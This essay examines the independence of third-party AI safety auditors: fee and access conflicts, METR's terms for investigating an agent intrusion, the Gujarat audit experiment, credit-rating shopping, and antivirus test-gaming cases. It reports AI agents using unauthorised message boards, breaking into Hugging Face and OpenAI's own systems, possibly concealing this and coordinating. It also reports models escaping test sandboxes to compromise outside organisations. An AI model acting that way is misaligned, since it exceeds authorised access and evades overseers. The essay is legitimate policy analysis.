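The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, divides outside assessment into three functions. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work by rerunning tests, reviewing the methods or examining the argument from the results to a claim of safety. In robustness work, the assessor tests the same claim with its own methods. In supplementation, the assessor lends the developer expertise or staff. The Forum acknowledges that supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims, so a developer that hires biologists to write a test hasn't had its conclusions checked.

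Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research separates fact generation from evidence analysis. Measuring how often a model finds a flag is fact generation, while using this result and others to judge whether the developer has shown its model to be safe is evidence analysis. Shlegeris's list covers METR and Apollo, but his definitions also apply to the other vendors.

| Service | Example | Forum's function | Facts or analysis |
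|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by the vendor's own methods | METR's capability tests, Apollo's scheming tests | Robustness | Produces facts |
| Tests built or run to a developer's order | EquiStamp's evaluations | Supplementation | Produces facts |
| Review of a developer's risk report | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Confirmation | Analyses evidence |
| Testing software | Promptfoo | Depends on who runs it | Produces facts |
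| Audit of a company's controls | SOC 2 | None, since the Forum leaves out compliance audits | Mainly analyses evidence |
| Certification of an AI agent | AIUC-1 | None, for the same reason | Both |

Shlegeris doubts that one organisation should do both jobs, because the skills seem very different. An organisation doing both also risks judging an argument that rests on its own tests.

### Fees and access

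Apollo's ban on fees that depend on the result removes the most direct temptation to please a client, but a vendor on a flat fee still wants the next contract.

The clearest warnings about fees come from ordinary compliance work. The Journal of Accountancy reports that accountants fear a push for "fast and easy" SOC reports will reduce quality and objectivity. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary the site files under A-LIGN, argues that a credible audit market stops careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. A-LIGN would benefit from rules that raised its cheaper rivals' costs. Still, the worry about undercutting is reasonable, because a company that needs only the certificate has little reason to pay for a deeper check.

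An assessor that refuses fees still depends on developers for access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says that developers give testers access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers said they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. Shlegeris says Redwood is less exposed to this pressure because it depends little on official relationships with developers.

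Whoever commissions an assessment can also limit its scope. KPMG was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to obtain an AIUC-1 certificate, according to CFO Dive, but the certificate covers one internal tool, an agent that interviews staff by voice. A KPMG executive called the certificate "evidence of rigor" that does not remove risk. A client who heard only that KPMG's AI was certified might assume that the certificate covered much more than one tool.

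### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in gives a detailed example of how terms on scope, access and editing rights work in practice. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed it and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

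OpenAI also set the review period, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. The report could therefore cover how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them.

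The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and they spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data.

That made the selection of data important. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out in its second draft that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators tested the larger set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript where an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had most of the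 relevant activity.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. That is less than 1% of the $71 million it had recently raised, so the value of the credits probably matters less than OpenAI's control over how the investigators could use them. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute to 180 million and then 400 million, and lifted the hacking filters that had blocked some of their work. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although METR says Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. They warn that their AI helpers were often unreliable.

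OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. METR quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in its private report. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. METR says at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, METR admits it knew that its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its substantive conclusions.

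These terms left METR room to disagree with OpenAI, since METR's account of the agents' motives differs from OpenAI's first account. In October, METR also published new weaknesses that it and Redwood had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of testing. But readers of the August report can't tell what was removed through the changes in emphasis and tone.

Anthropic has proposed broader access with a similar right to redact. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*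 that the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose. Readers would at least know when a redaction mattered if the evaluator published a statement like METR's, though they would have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

### Shares and staff

A developer that owns part of a testing company gains when the tester does well, and the tester may hesitate to embarrass an owner. RunSybil, a startup whose AI agents break into companies' software to find weaknesses, raised $40 million in March 2026. Goldman (2026) lists the Anthology Fund, run by Anthropic and Menlo Ventures, among RunSybil's investors. RunSybil tests business software, so the conflict would be direct only if it assessed an Anthropic product. Apollo's rules would forbid it from accepting an investment like this from a developer it evaluates.

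Gray Swan has a closer link to a company whose models it tests. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, as Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* mentions. Madrona, an investor in Gray Swan, presents the board seat as a qualification. It may well be one, but it also means Kolter has duties to both Gray Swan and OpenAI, which readers of Gray Swan's results in an OpenAI system card would want to know. The seat doesn't show that any result was wrong.

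People also move between AI developers and assurance vendors. A former OpenAI security employee founded RunSybil, and AIUC's founders include people from Anthropic. Some movement is unavoidable, because few people outside the developers understand the newest models. Barnes, METR's founder, says METR has to compete with the developers for staff to judge their increasingly complex safety arguments. Evaluators may soften their criticism of a developer they hope to work for, or share the assumptions of one they used to work for.

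Working inside a developer could have the same effect without anyone changing jobs. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law who directs a consultancy, calls Amodei's plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, expects evaluators to make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. But Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo would probably sell more evaluations if developers had their models tested earlier, but the message boards that appeared during training support its argument.

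### Selling the test and the repair

Several vendors find faults and also sell ways to fix them. Gray Swan makes Shade, which attacks AI systems automatically, and Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour while a system is in use. Irregular recommends safeguards based on its tests, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Irregular, adds in *Partnering with Irregular* that the company designs defences and creates compliance standards. Apollo evaluates agents and is building software to monitor them.

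Selling both safety testing and repairs can bias a vendor's results in either direction. The vendor gains by finding alarming faults before a sale and by finding that the repair works afterwards. But knowledge of attacks helps in building defences, and separating the two businesses completely would lose some of that benefit.

Gray Swan also trains both its products, Shade and Cygnal, on attacks from its Arena, where more than 15,000 people compete to break AI models. If a customer used Shade to test a system that Cygnal protects, the attacks might resemble those that Cygnal had learned to stop. The customer would get a better estimate of the system's security by adding a test from a vendor with different attacks.

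AIUC combines even more roles, since it maintains the standard, approves the auditors and offers insurance. Sensiba, an audit firm, advertises provisional accreditation while it completes a witness audit, in which it has to show its work on a real case. Offering insurance could make AIUC stricter if AIUC bears the losses when a certified agent fails. It could also make AIUC more lenient if easier certification attracts more customers and other insurers carry most of the risk.

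### When a developer buys the tester

Buying a testing company creates a closer tie than hiring it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) recounts that Promptfoo started in 2024 as an open-source framework and grew into a commercial platform for developers and corporate security teams. OpenAI says that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust Promptfoo's tools. It did not disclose the purchase price, but said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI "coworkers".

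A business could then test its OpenAI agents with OpenAI's own tool. Building tests into the platform may lead more customers to run them, which would be a gain. But a customer choosing between OpenAI and a rival would have good reason to use a second tool as well.

Meta's deal with Scale AI raises the same problem without a full takeover. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for a 49% stake, and Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. A Meta competitor that submits a model to Scale AI's private leaderboards therefore has to trust a company that Meta partly owns.

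### The case for secret methods, and the trouble with comparing them

Vendors keep their methods private partly because good tests are expensive to build and easy to copy. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, based on serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp would have to buy the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against governments such as Russia's and North Korea's. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone wrote a task. Publishing the finished test would ruin it and help attackers. EquiStamp would be selling this test, but anyone else who built it would face the same costs.

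Secrecy also makes a test harder to game. If Gray Swan published its collection of more than a million attacks, developers could train their models on it, which would make it much less useful as a test, and rivals could use it to build competing products.

A developer is unlikely to open its systems to an assessor who might reveal its secrets. Apollo gives each new project its highest level of secrecy by default and requires a reason to lower it. But holding confidential material makes an assessor a target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

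The main objection to a secret method is that nobody can compare it with a rival's. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that assessors design and analyse their tests differently, and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to the results. Suppose two vendors use equally good attacks on the same model, and each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success. A vendor that makes one attempt per task would report a success rate of 3%, while a vendor that makes ten would report about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). A developer that knew this could hire the first vendor, and the public would see only a reassuring figure from an independent firm.

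Secrecy can also hide a vendor's mistakes. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet during Irregular's hacking tests and compromised outside organisations. OpenAI says the tests were supposed to be isolated, but Irregular had misconfigured the environment. Irregular had also given a fictional target the same name as a real website. The Next Web (2026) calls this a "single point of failure" because three competing developers relied on the same tester.

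Irregular then published findings from its own investigation, but did not say how many incidents there were. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that nothing in the account was "falsifiable by an outside reader" (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). Two other critics in the article work for security companies that may compete with Irregular, but readers can easily check Woodward's complaint. The UK AI Security Institute's report on its own testing incidents that month gave the number of incidents, the models involved and when the incidents were detected.

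The arguments for secrecy apply mainly to vendors that produce facts, such as test results. In Shlegeris's list, assessors hide their own methods only when they run tests. Vendors that only analyse evidence have no attacks to protect, so they can publish their reasoning unless it would reveal a developer's secrets. Even testers could publish the number of attempts, the time limit and the rule for success without releasing any attacks.

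Shlegeris argues that making developers easy to compare pressures them to behave better but makes them less willing to share information. METR deliberately made it very hard to compare developers in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which draws on companies' private information.

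## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that relies on a developer for fees or access has something to lose by reporting bad news.

### What an honest report costs

Let V be the fees an auditor expects from a client in future, and q the extra chance of losing that client if the auditor reports a serious fault instead of hiding it. Let p be the chance that someone catches a false report, and F the penalty. Looking only at money, honesty pays if:

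p × F > q × V

Suppose a client is worth $10 million in future fees, and an honest bad report has a 50% chance of ending the relationship. The auditor then expects to lose $5 million by reporting honestly. A $20 million penalty deters a false report only if the chance of detection is above 25%. If the chance is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $50 million. Many testing firms are too small to pay such penalties. A firm with only $4 million to lose would gain from a false report even if it were certain to be caught.

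The penalty for a discredited auditor can include losing other clients. This deters lenient audits only if clients want a strict auditor, because a reputation for leniency attracts clients who want an easy pass. Even a famous name doesn't guarantee a strict audit, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen showed in its audits of Enron.

Reforms can raise p or F, or lower q or V. A ban like Apollo Research's on fees that depend on the result changes none of the four.

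### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required each highly polluting plant to submit a yearly audit from a firm that the plant hired and paid. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

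These safeguards had little effect. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

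- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about 10 days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

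Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75–100% of it, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

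The four changes cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the whole improvement, because some firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

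About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme polluters, so those plants risked the most from an honest report. The estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants and roughly halves when Duflo and colleagues cap the top 1% of readings.

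### What the experiment can't separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses. The bonuses may have contributed, because reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual one when they began. But the researchers introduced them for everyone in the scheme at the same time, so something else that changed then could explain the rise.

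Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, they can look for a lenient one even when payment is central. Without repeat measurements, an auditor can take the higher pay and work as before, or accept a bribe. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the work. This experiment therefore gives much weaker support to a reform of AI auditing that copies only one part than to one that copies all four.

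Some AI audits are also easier to check with repeat measurements than others. A second team can rerun a hacking test if the developer has kept the same model version and the first team has kept its settings, but it can't remeasure an opinion on whether a developer's safety argument is convincing. The plants cleaned up because a regulator was ready to punish them, whereas an honest AI audit that nobody acts on might inform the public better without making any model safer.

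### When borrowers pay for their own ratings

Credit ratings are a closer match for expert opinion. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors once paid for these judgements. Moody's began charging the issuers of bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

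The average rise was small, about a fifth of a rating category, but it occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. A conflict of interest would produce this pattern.

But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switch and found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. More optimistic ratings were also followed by higher profits. The study attributes these results to the additional private information that an agency should get from a contract with the issuer. If so, some of the rise that Jiang and colleagues found may reflect better knowledge of the companies. AI auditors face a similar trade-off, since a developer may show more to a firm it has chosen than to one it hasn't.

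The defence is weaker for the complex securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Researchers distinguish two ways the ratings of these securities became inflated. In rating shopping, an issuer approaches several agencies and publishes only the best ratings. In rating catering, an agency gives a higher rating than its own judgement supports to win or keep the issuer's business.

The evidence points to both. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that securities with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers had hidden worse ratings. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that among top-rated slices of pooled debt, those rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, which shopping alone would not produce. The agencies had also raised ratings above what their own models supported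 when a competitor used more lenient assumptions.

This is a problem for the claim that competition will improve AI auditing. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* argues that competition between licensed verifiers "drives a race to the top on evaluations". Competition could have that effect if customers reward rigour or a regulator removes lax verifiers, but customers in the ratings market often wanted lenient ratings.

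Europe responded in 2013 by requiring at least two ratings for such securities. In *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025) studied the prices of 12,469 European securities issued from 1998 to 2018. After the reforms, investors no longer treated identical ratings from different agencies as a warning sign, which suggests they worried less about catering. Signs of shopping persisted. The change in investors' attitudes may also be partly due to the crisis, which had made everyone more careful.

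A second opinion helps, but companies can still shop for a favorable auditor. Suppose, for example, that each of three auditors independently has a 40% chance of passing a model.

| What the developer must publish | Auditors it hires | Chance of a clean public record |
|---|---|---|
| One report | One | 40% |
| One report | Three, publishing the best | 78% |
| Two reports | Two | 16% |
| Two reports | Three, publishing the best two | 35% |

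Requiring two reports makes a clean record much harder to get, but a developer that can withhold a third report still more than doubles its chances. If developers had to disclose every auditor before work began, a missing report would be easy to notice.

### Four ways to pay for AI audits

If the developer hires the auditor, rules can limit the conflict of interest but not remove it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that payment not depend on the results and that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit. It also treats a client's fees as "material" when they are large enough that people could reasonably see them as a threat to the auditor's independence. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which goes further. It recommends that evaluators working inside a developer have no other significant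 business with it and keep full editorial control. It also recommends that the developer admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree. Public disagreement would make it riskier for an evaluator to go easy on the developer, because a lenient report would appear next to a stricter one.

With a shared pool, developers don't pay their auditors directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into an independently run fund, partly to avoid the antitrust problems of competitors pooling resources. Only assessors with a record of this kind of testing and strong internal security would qualify. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic also supports pooled funding, along with licensing and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. But a pool changes little if the developer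 still picks who gets the money, because the auditor still risks losing the V in the inequality.

Government institutes don't depend on audit fees, but they do need a budget, and they rely on developers' goodwill unless a law gives them access. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests volunteered models on data their developers haven't seen. *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (ANSI, 2026) reports that the first three tasks are in image analysis, for quantum science, genomics and public safety. The method would suit AI safety tests, but the programme doesn't yet provide them.

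Insurers and business customers could also pay for audits, or refuse to deal with a developer that has none. The Decoder identifies this as a possible source of pressure where governments don't require audits. An insurer that has to cover the losses has good reason to want an accurate audit, but other paying clients may not. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which business students played rating analysts. They gave a company higher ratings if an important client had bet on its success, and lower ratings if the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were more sophisticated. Students aren't professional analysts, but the result suggests that an auditor might be lenient with a model that its client has already built into a product. Buyers also have little reason to pay for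 tests of harms that would fall on other people.

### The clearinghouse proposal

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh (Federation of American Scientists, 28 September 2026), sets out the fullest plan for taking the choice of auditor away from developers. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. Developers would opt in to a fee that funds the system and helps new auditing firms enter the market.

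Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under public oversight because they expect federal agencies to become less able to judge technical questions neutrally. They cite two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, which they say limit agencies' expertise and independence.

Assigning auditors to developers could greatly reduce the auditor's incentive to favor the developer. In the earlier example, a $20 million penalty worked only if the chance of detection was above 25%. Suppose assignment removes the developer's power over audit contracts, but the developer still buys $4 million of other services from the auditor. If an unfavorable report has a 50% chance of ending that business, the auditor's expected loss is $2 million, and the same penalty works if the chance of detection is above 10%. Banning the other services would remove that expected loss too.

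The opt-in fee is a weak point because a developer that expects a bad report could stay out of a voluntary scheme, whereas plants in Gujarat could not refuse their assigned auditor. A participant might also commission a second, friendlier audit and publicise that one. The US has faced this problem with credit ratings. After the financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study ways of assigning rating agencies to complex securities and, unless it found a better alternative, to adopt a system that stopped issuers from choosing their first rater (U.S. Code, 2010). SEC staff concluded in 2012 that random assignment could reduce the conflict of interest but might fail because issuers could buy extra ratings elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). The SEC did not adopt an assignment system.

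Assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. AI has far fewer specialists. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), a US government report, cites consultation respondents who warned of a shortage of qualified evaluators, computing power and funding. Suppose five organisations can test a model's hacking ability in depth and three already sell something to the developer. The clearinghouse would have two left, and would have to hire both if it followed the AI Evaluator Forum's advice to use several at once.

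The clearinghouse could relax its conflict rules for narrow tasks. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that people who recently left a developer could work as subcontractors on a specific technical question while someone else leads the audit. Funding new audit firms would help more in the long run, but specialists take years to train, and developers compete to hire them.

Deep access makes it difficult to change auditors every year, because each new auditor would spend much of its time learning how the company works. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and still had to ask for data they couldn't search for themselves. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor has high starting costs, as in financial auditing. For AI, that could mean a fixed term of perhaps three years that the developer can't cut short. The auditor would have time to learn the systems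 without having to please the developer to keep the job, although three years is also long enough for auditors to become friends with the developer's staff.

The developer would also have to give an auditor it didn't choose as much access as it would give one it chose. In a voluntary scheme, the clearinghouse's membership terms could specify the required access, including the right to search internal records and rerun tests. Strict terms would make the audits more useful but give reluctant developers another reason not to join.

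## How antivirus products came to be tested

Antivirus testers have never had a clearinghouse to assign their work, but they have decades of experience with secret test material and with vendors who game tests or object to them. An antivirus product tries to recognise and block malware, which is software written to do harm. Testers need real malware to measure how well a product works, but publishing a whole collection would supply attackers. Vendors could also tune their products to the published samples, so a product might detect all 1,000 samples in a collection and still miss 40% of the malware its users encounter.

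### A harmless file and a shared list

The EICAR test file is a harmless 68-byte file that every antivirus product should detect. Two research groups, EICAR and CARO, developed it so that people could try out a product without risking a real infection, according to EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile*. The file can be public because a vendor gains nothing by tuning a product to it, but detecting it shows only that the product is switched on. Virus Bulletin, a British security publication and testing lab, scans the file for this purpose soon after it sets up a product, according to Grooten (2018) in *Throwback Thursday*.

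To compare products, testers needed real samples. The WildList Organization kept a list of malware that was infecting users' computers, or "in the wild", and Virus Bulletin based its VB100 award on it. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures* required a product to detect everything on the list and raise no false alarms on a set of clean files. Without the second condition, a product that blocked every file would get a perfect score, just as a model that refuses every request does on many safety tests.

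AV-Comparatives, an Austrian lab that runs rival tests, argued that the WildList was easy to pass and survived because a 100% score was good marketing. It also complained that the list included very old threats and that only some vendors received the matching samples. Hawes (2008), in *A commitment to quality and reliability*, replied for Virus Bulletin that critics had misunderstood its award, which was a regular check on a vendor's competence and reliability. A vendor that missed malware on a known list probably had a problem, but passing was weak evidence of how its product would handle new malware.

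VB100 now relies mainly on threats that Virus Bulletin has recently seen in the wild. The pass mark is lower. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors*, a product must detect at least 75% of malicious files and raise false alarms on at most 0.05% of clean ones. The limit on false alarms is looser than it looks. On a computer with 10,000 files, one of them malicious, a product that just meets both conditions would have a 75% chance of catching the malicious file and would wrongly flag about five clean ones.

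### Live threats

VB100 tests whether a product recognises a malicious file without running it. Many products also block dangerous websites or stop a program once it misbehaves, and scanning stored files does not test these defences. In a dynamic test, the tester exposes a computer to a live threat, for example by trying to run the malware. *Testing of Dynamic Detection* (2007), from the German lab AV-TEST, discusses how to run such tests. In *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016), the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body of vendors and testers, considers them more realistic because they mimic what happens on a victim's machine.

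Labs now test antivirus products routinely. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Threats Demand Real Results* (2026) covers a four-month test of 20 home-user products against threats that included malicious web addresses. AVLab, another tester, collects malware with honeypots, decoy systems that attract attacks.

Vendors update their products constantly, so a fair test exposes all the products to a threat at about the same time. Otherwise, a product tested on Tuesday may have an update that its rival lacked on Monday. The tester also records what the malware did to files and system settings and what it sent over the network. Outsiders need these records because they can rarely repeat the test exactly. By the time they try, the malicious website may have vanished and the products will have changed.

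### The cheating cases of 2015

Fresh samples make it hard for a vendor to memorise a test, but the vendor can still submit a special version of its product. On 30 April 2015, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly accused the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 of doing this.

Qihoo's product had four detection engines. In every version Qihoo submitted for testing, an engine from the rival vendor Bitdefender was on and Qihoo's own was off, according to the joint statement in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*. Customers got the opposite settings by default. The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) reported the labs' statement that the default settings gave considerably less protection and probably more false alarms. Versions with the test settings were also on apparently public parts of Qihoo's websites, so a tester who downloaded the product there would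 still not have received the version most customers used.

The labs revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo that year. Qihoo denied supplying a different version and withdrew from all three labs' tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. By October 2017 AV-TEST was certifying Qihoo's product again. It issued separate certificates for the default engine and for a version with the Avira and Bitdefender engines, so buyers could see which settings had earned which result.

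Tencent, another Chinese vendor, had gamed a different kind of test, which measures how much a product slows down a computer. Days after the Qihoo announcement, the labs said Tencent's product contained optimisations designed to improve its ratings in AV-TEST's performance tests. These optimisations gave ordinary users little benefit and could weaken their protection. In The Register (2015), one tester described a whitelist of programs that the product didn't scan, which appeared to change whenever the labs changed the programs in their tests. The tester blamed this on the product's feedback systems, which sent data from users' computers back to Tencent. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a developer can log their questions.

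The testers exposed Tencent by renaming their tools. iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* reported that Tencent's performance then fell significantly, which showed that its product had been detecting the test. Comparing the submitted product with the public one would not have revealed this, because the optimisations were in all of Tencent's recent public versions. The labs revoked the affected 2015 awards, but Tencent was back in AV-Comparatives' tests by 2019.

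### CrowdStrike against NSS Labs

Vendors have also tried to control who tests their products. In April 2016 the security company CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs, a testing firm in Texas, to test its Falcon product privately. CrowdStrike rejected the results as inaccurate, and NSS later told CrowdStrike it would run a public test. CrowdStrike's standard terms barred customers from giving third parties access to the product and from carrying out "any competitive analysis". CrowdStrike said NSS had obtained a copy through one of its customers, Constellation.

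On 10 February 2017 CrowdStrike sued to stop NSS from presenting its results four days later at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. The US District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block the report in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* The judge reasoned that NSS's business would be in jeopardy if any company that questioned its methods could stop publication, that the public had a strong interest in the results, and that CrowdStrike could rebut them if they were wrong.

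The ruling did not settle whether a vendor can enforce a licence term that prohibits testing. The judge mentioned a 2016 law that voids form-contract terms restricting performance assessments, but found that any breach would have been by Constellation and in the past.

NSS published the report, which gave Falcon a "caution" rating. In May 2019 the two companies reached a confidential settlement, and NSS apologised for publishing inaccurate results. It said the test was incomplete and that Falcon had not been "properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled", according to SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing*. Because the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell how much the apology reflects a re-examination of the test and how much it was a condition of ending the lawsuits. If the apology is accurate, the public debate the judge hoped for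 took more than two years to correct a basic error.

### NSS Labs against the vendors

In September 2018 NSS brought an antitrust case against AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. NSS alleged that vendors had agreed to boycott any tester that didn't follow AMTSO's new testing standard, and that they used licence terms to prevent comparative tests. The standard requires testers to tell vendors about a test in advance, which NSS argued let vendors tailor their products to the threats in the test.

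AMTSO claimed partial protection under a US law for organisations that set standards. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to accept the claim without evidence, because the law requires a balance of interests and AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers. It warned that requiring 70% of the vote, for example, doesn't ensure consensus if one group holds most of the votes.

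In August 2019 the US District Court for the Northern District of California left that question open. Its *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* dismissed the case on other grounds but let NSS revise its complaint. NSS had not shown that AMTSO or ESET had joined a conspiracy, and ESET had voted against the standard. Following the standard was also voluntary, and NSS was still testing without giving notice. The judge did not hear evidence on whether a boycott had taken place.

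According to Wilson Sonsini, Symantec's law firm, NSS revised its complaint in October and dropped the case on 3 December, the day before its reply to a new motion to dismiss was due. NSS kept the right to sue again, but closed in October 2020. It blamed the pandemic, though former employees told SearchSecurity that its financial troubles had started earlier.

In 2019, while the case was ongoing, NSS began hiding the names of vendors with low scores in one of its main tests. Its chief executive called this a "promote, not demote" approach. There is no evidence that the lawsuits caused the change, but buyers could no longer see which vendors had scored poorly in that test, the kind of information CrowdStrike had tried and failed to suppress in court.

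### How AMTSO's standard works

AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (version 1.2, 2019) explains the process in detail, though testers now use version 1.3. The tester first sends vendors a plan covering the method, the products, the scoring and the general origin of the samples. Vendors can ask to be left out of the test, but the tester may refuse.

A vendor can then choose to become a "participant", which must disclose any unusual difference between the product in the test and the one customers get. This would cover Qihoo's settings. The vendor must also disclose features that treat files differently because of names that testers are known to use, which would cover the kind of recognition that exposed Tencent. In return, it may publish comments on the results and check that the tester has configured its product correctly. Such a check might have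 caught the error NSS admitted in its Falcon test.

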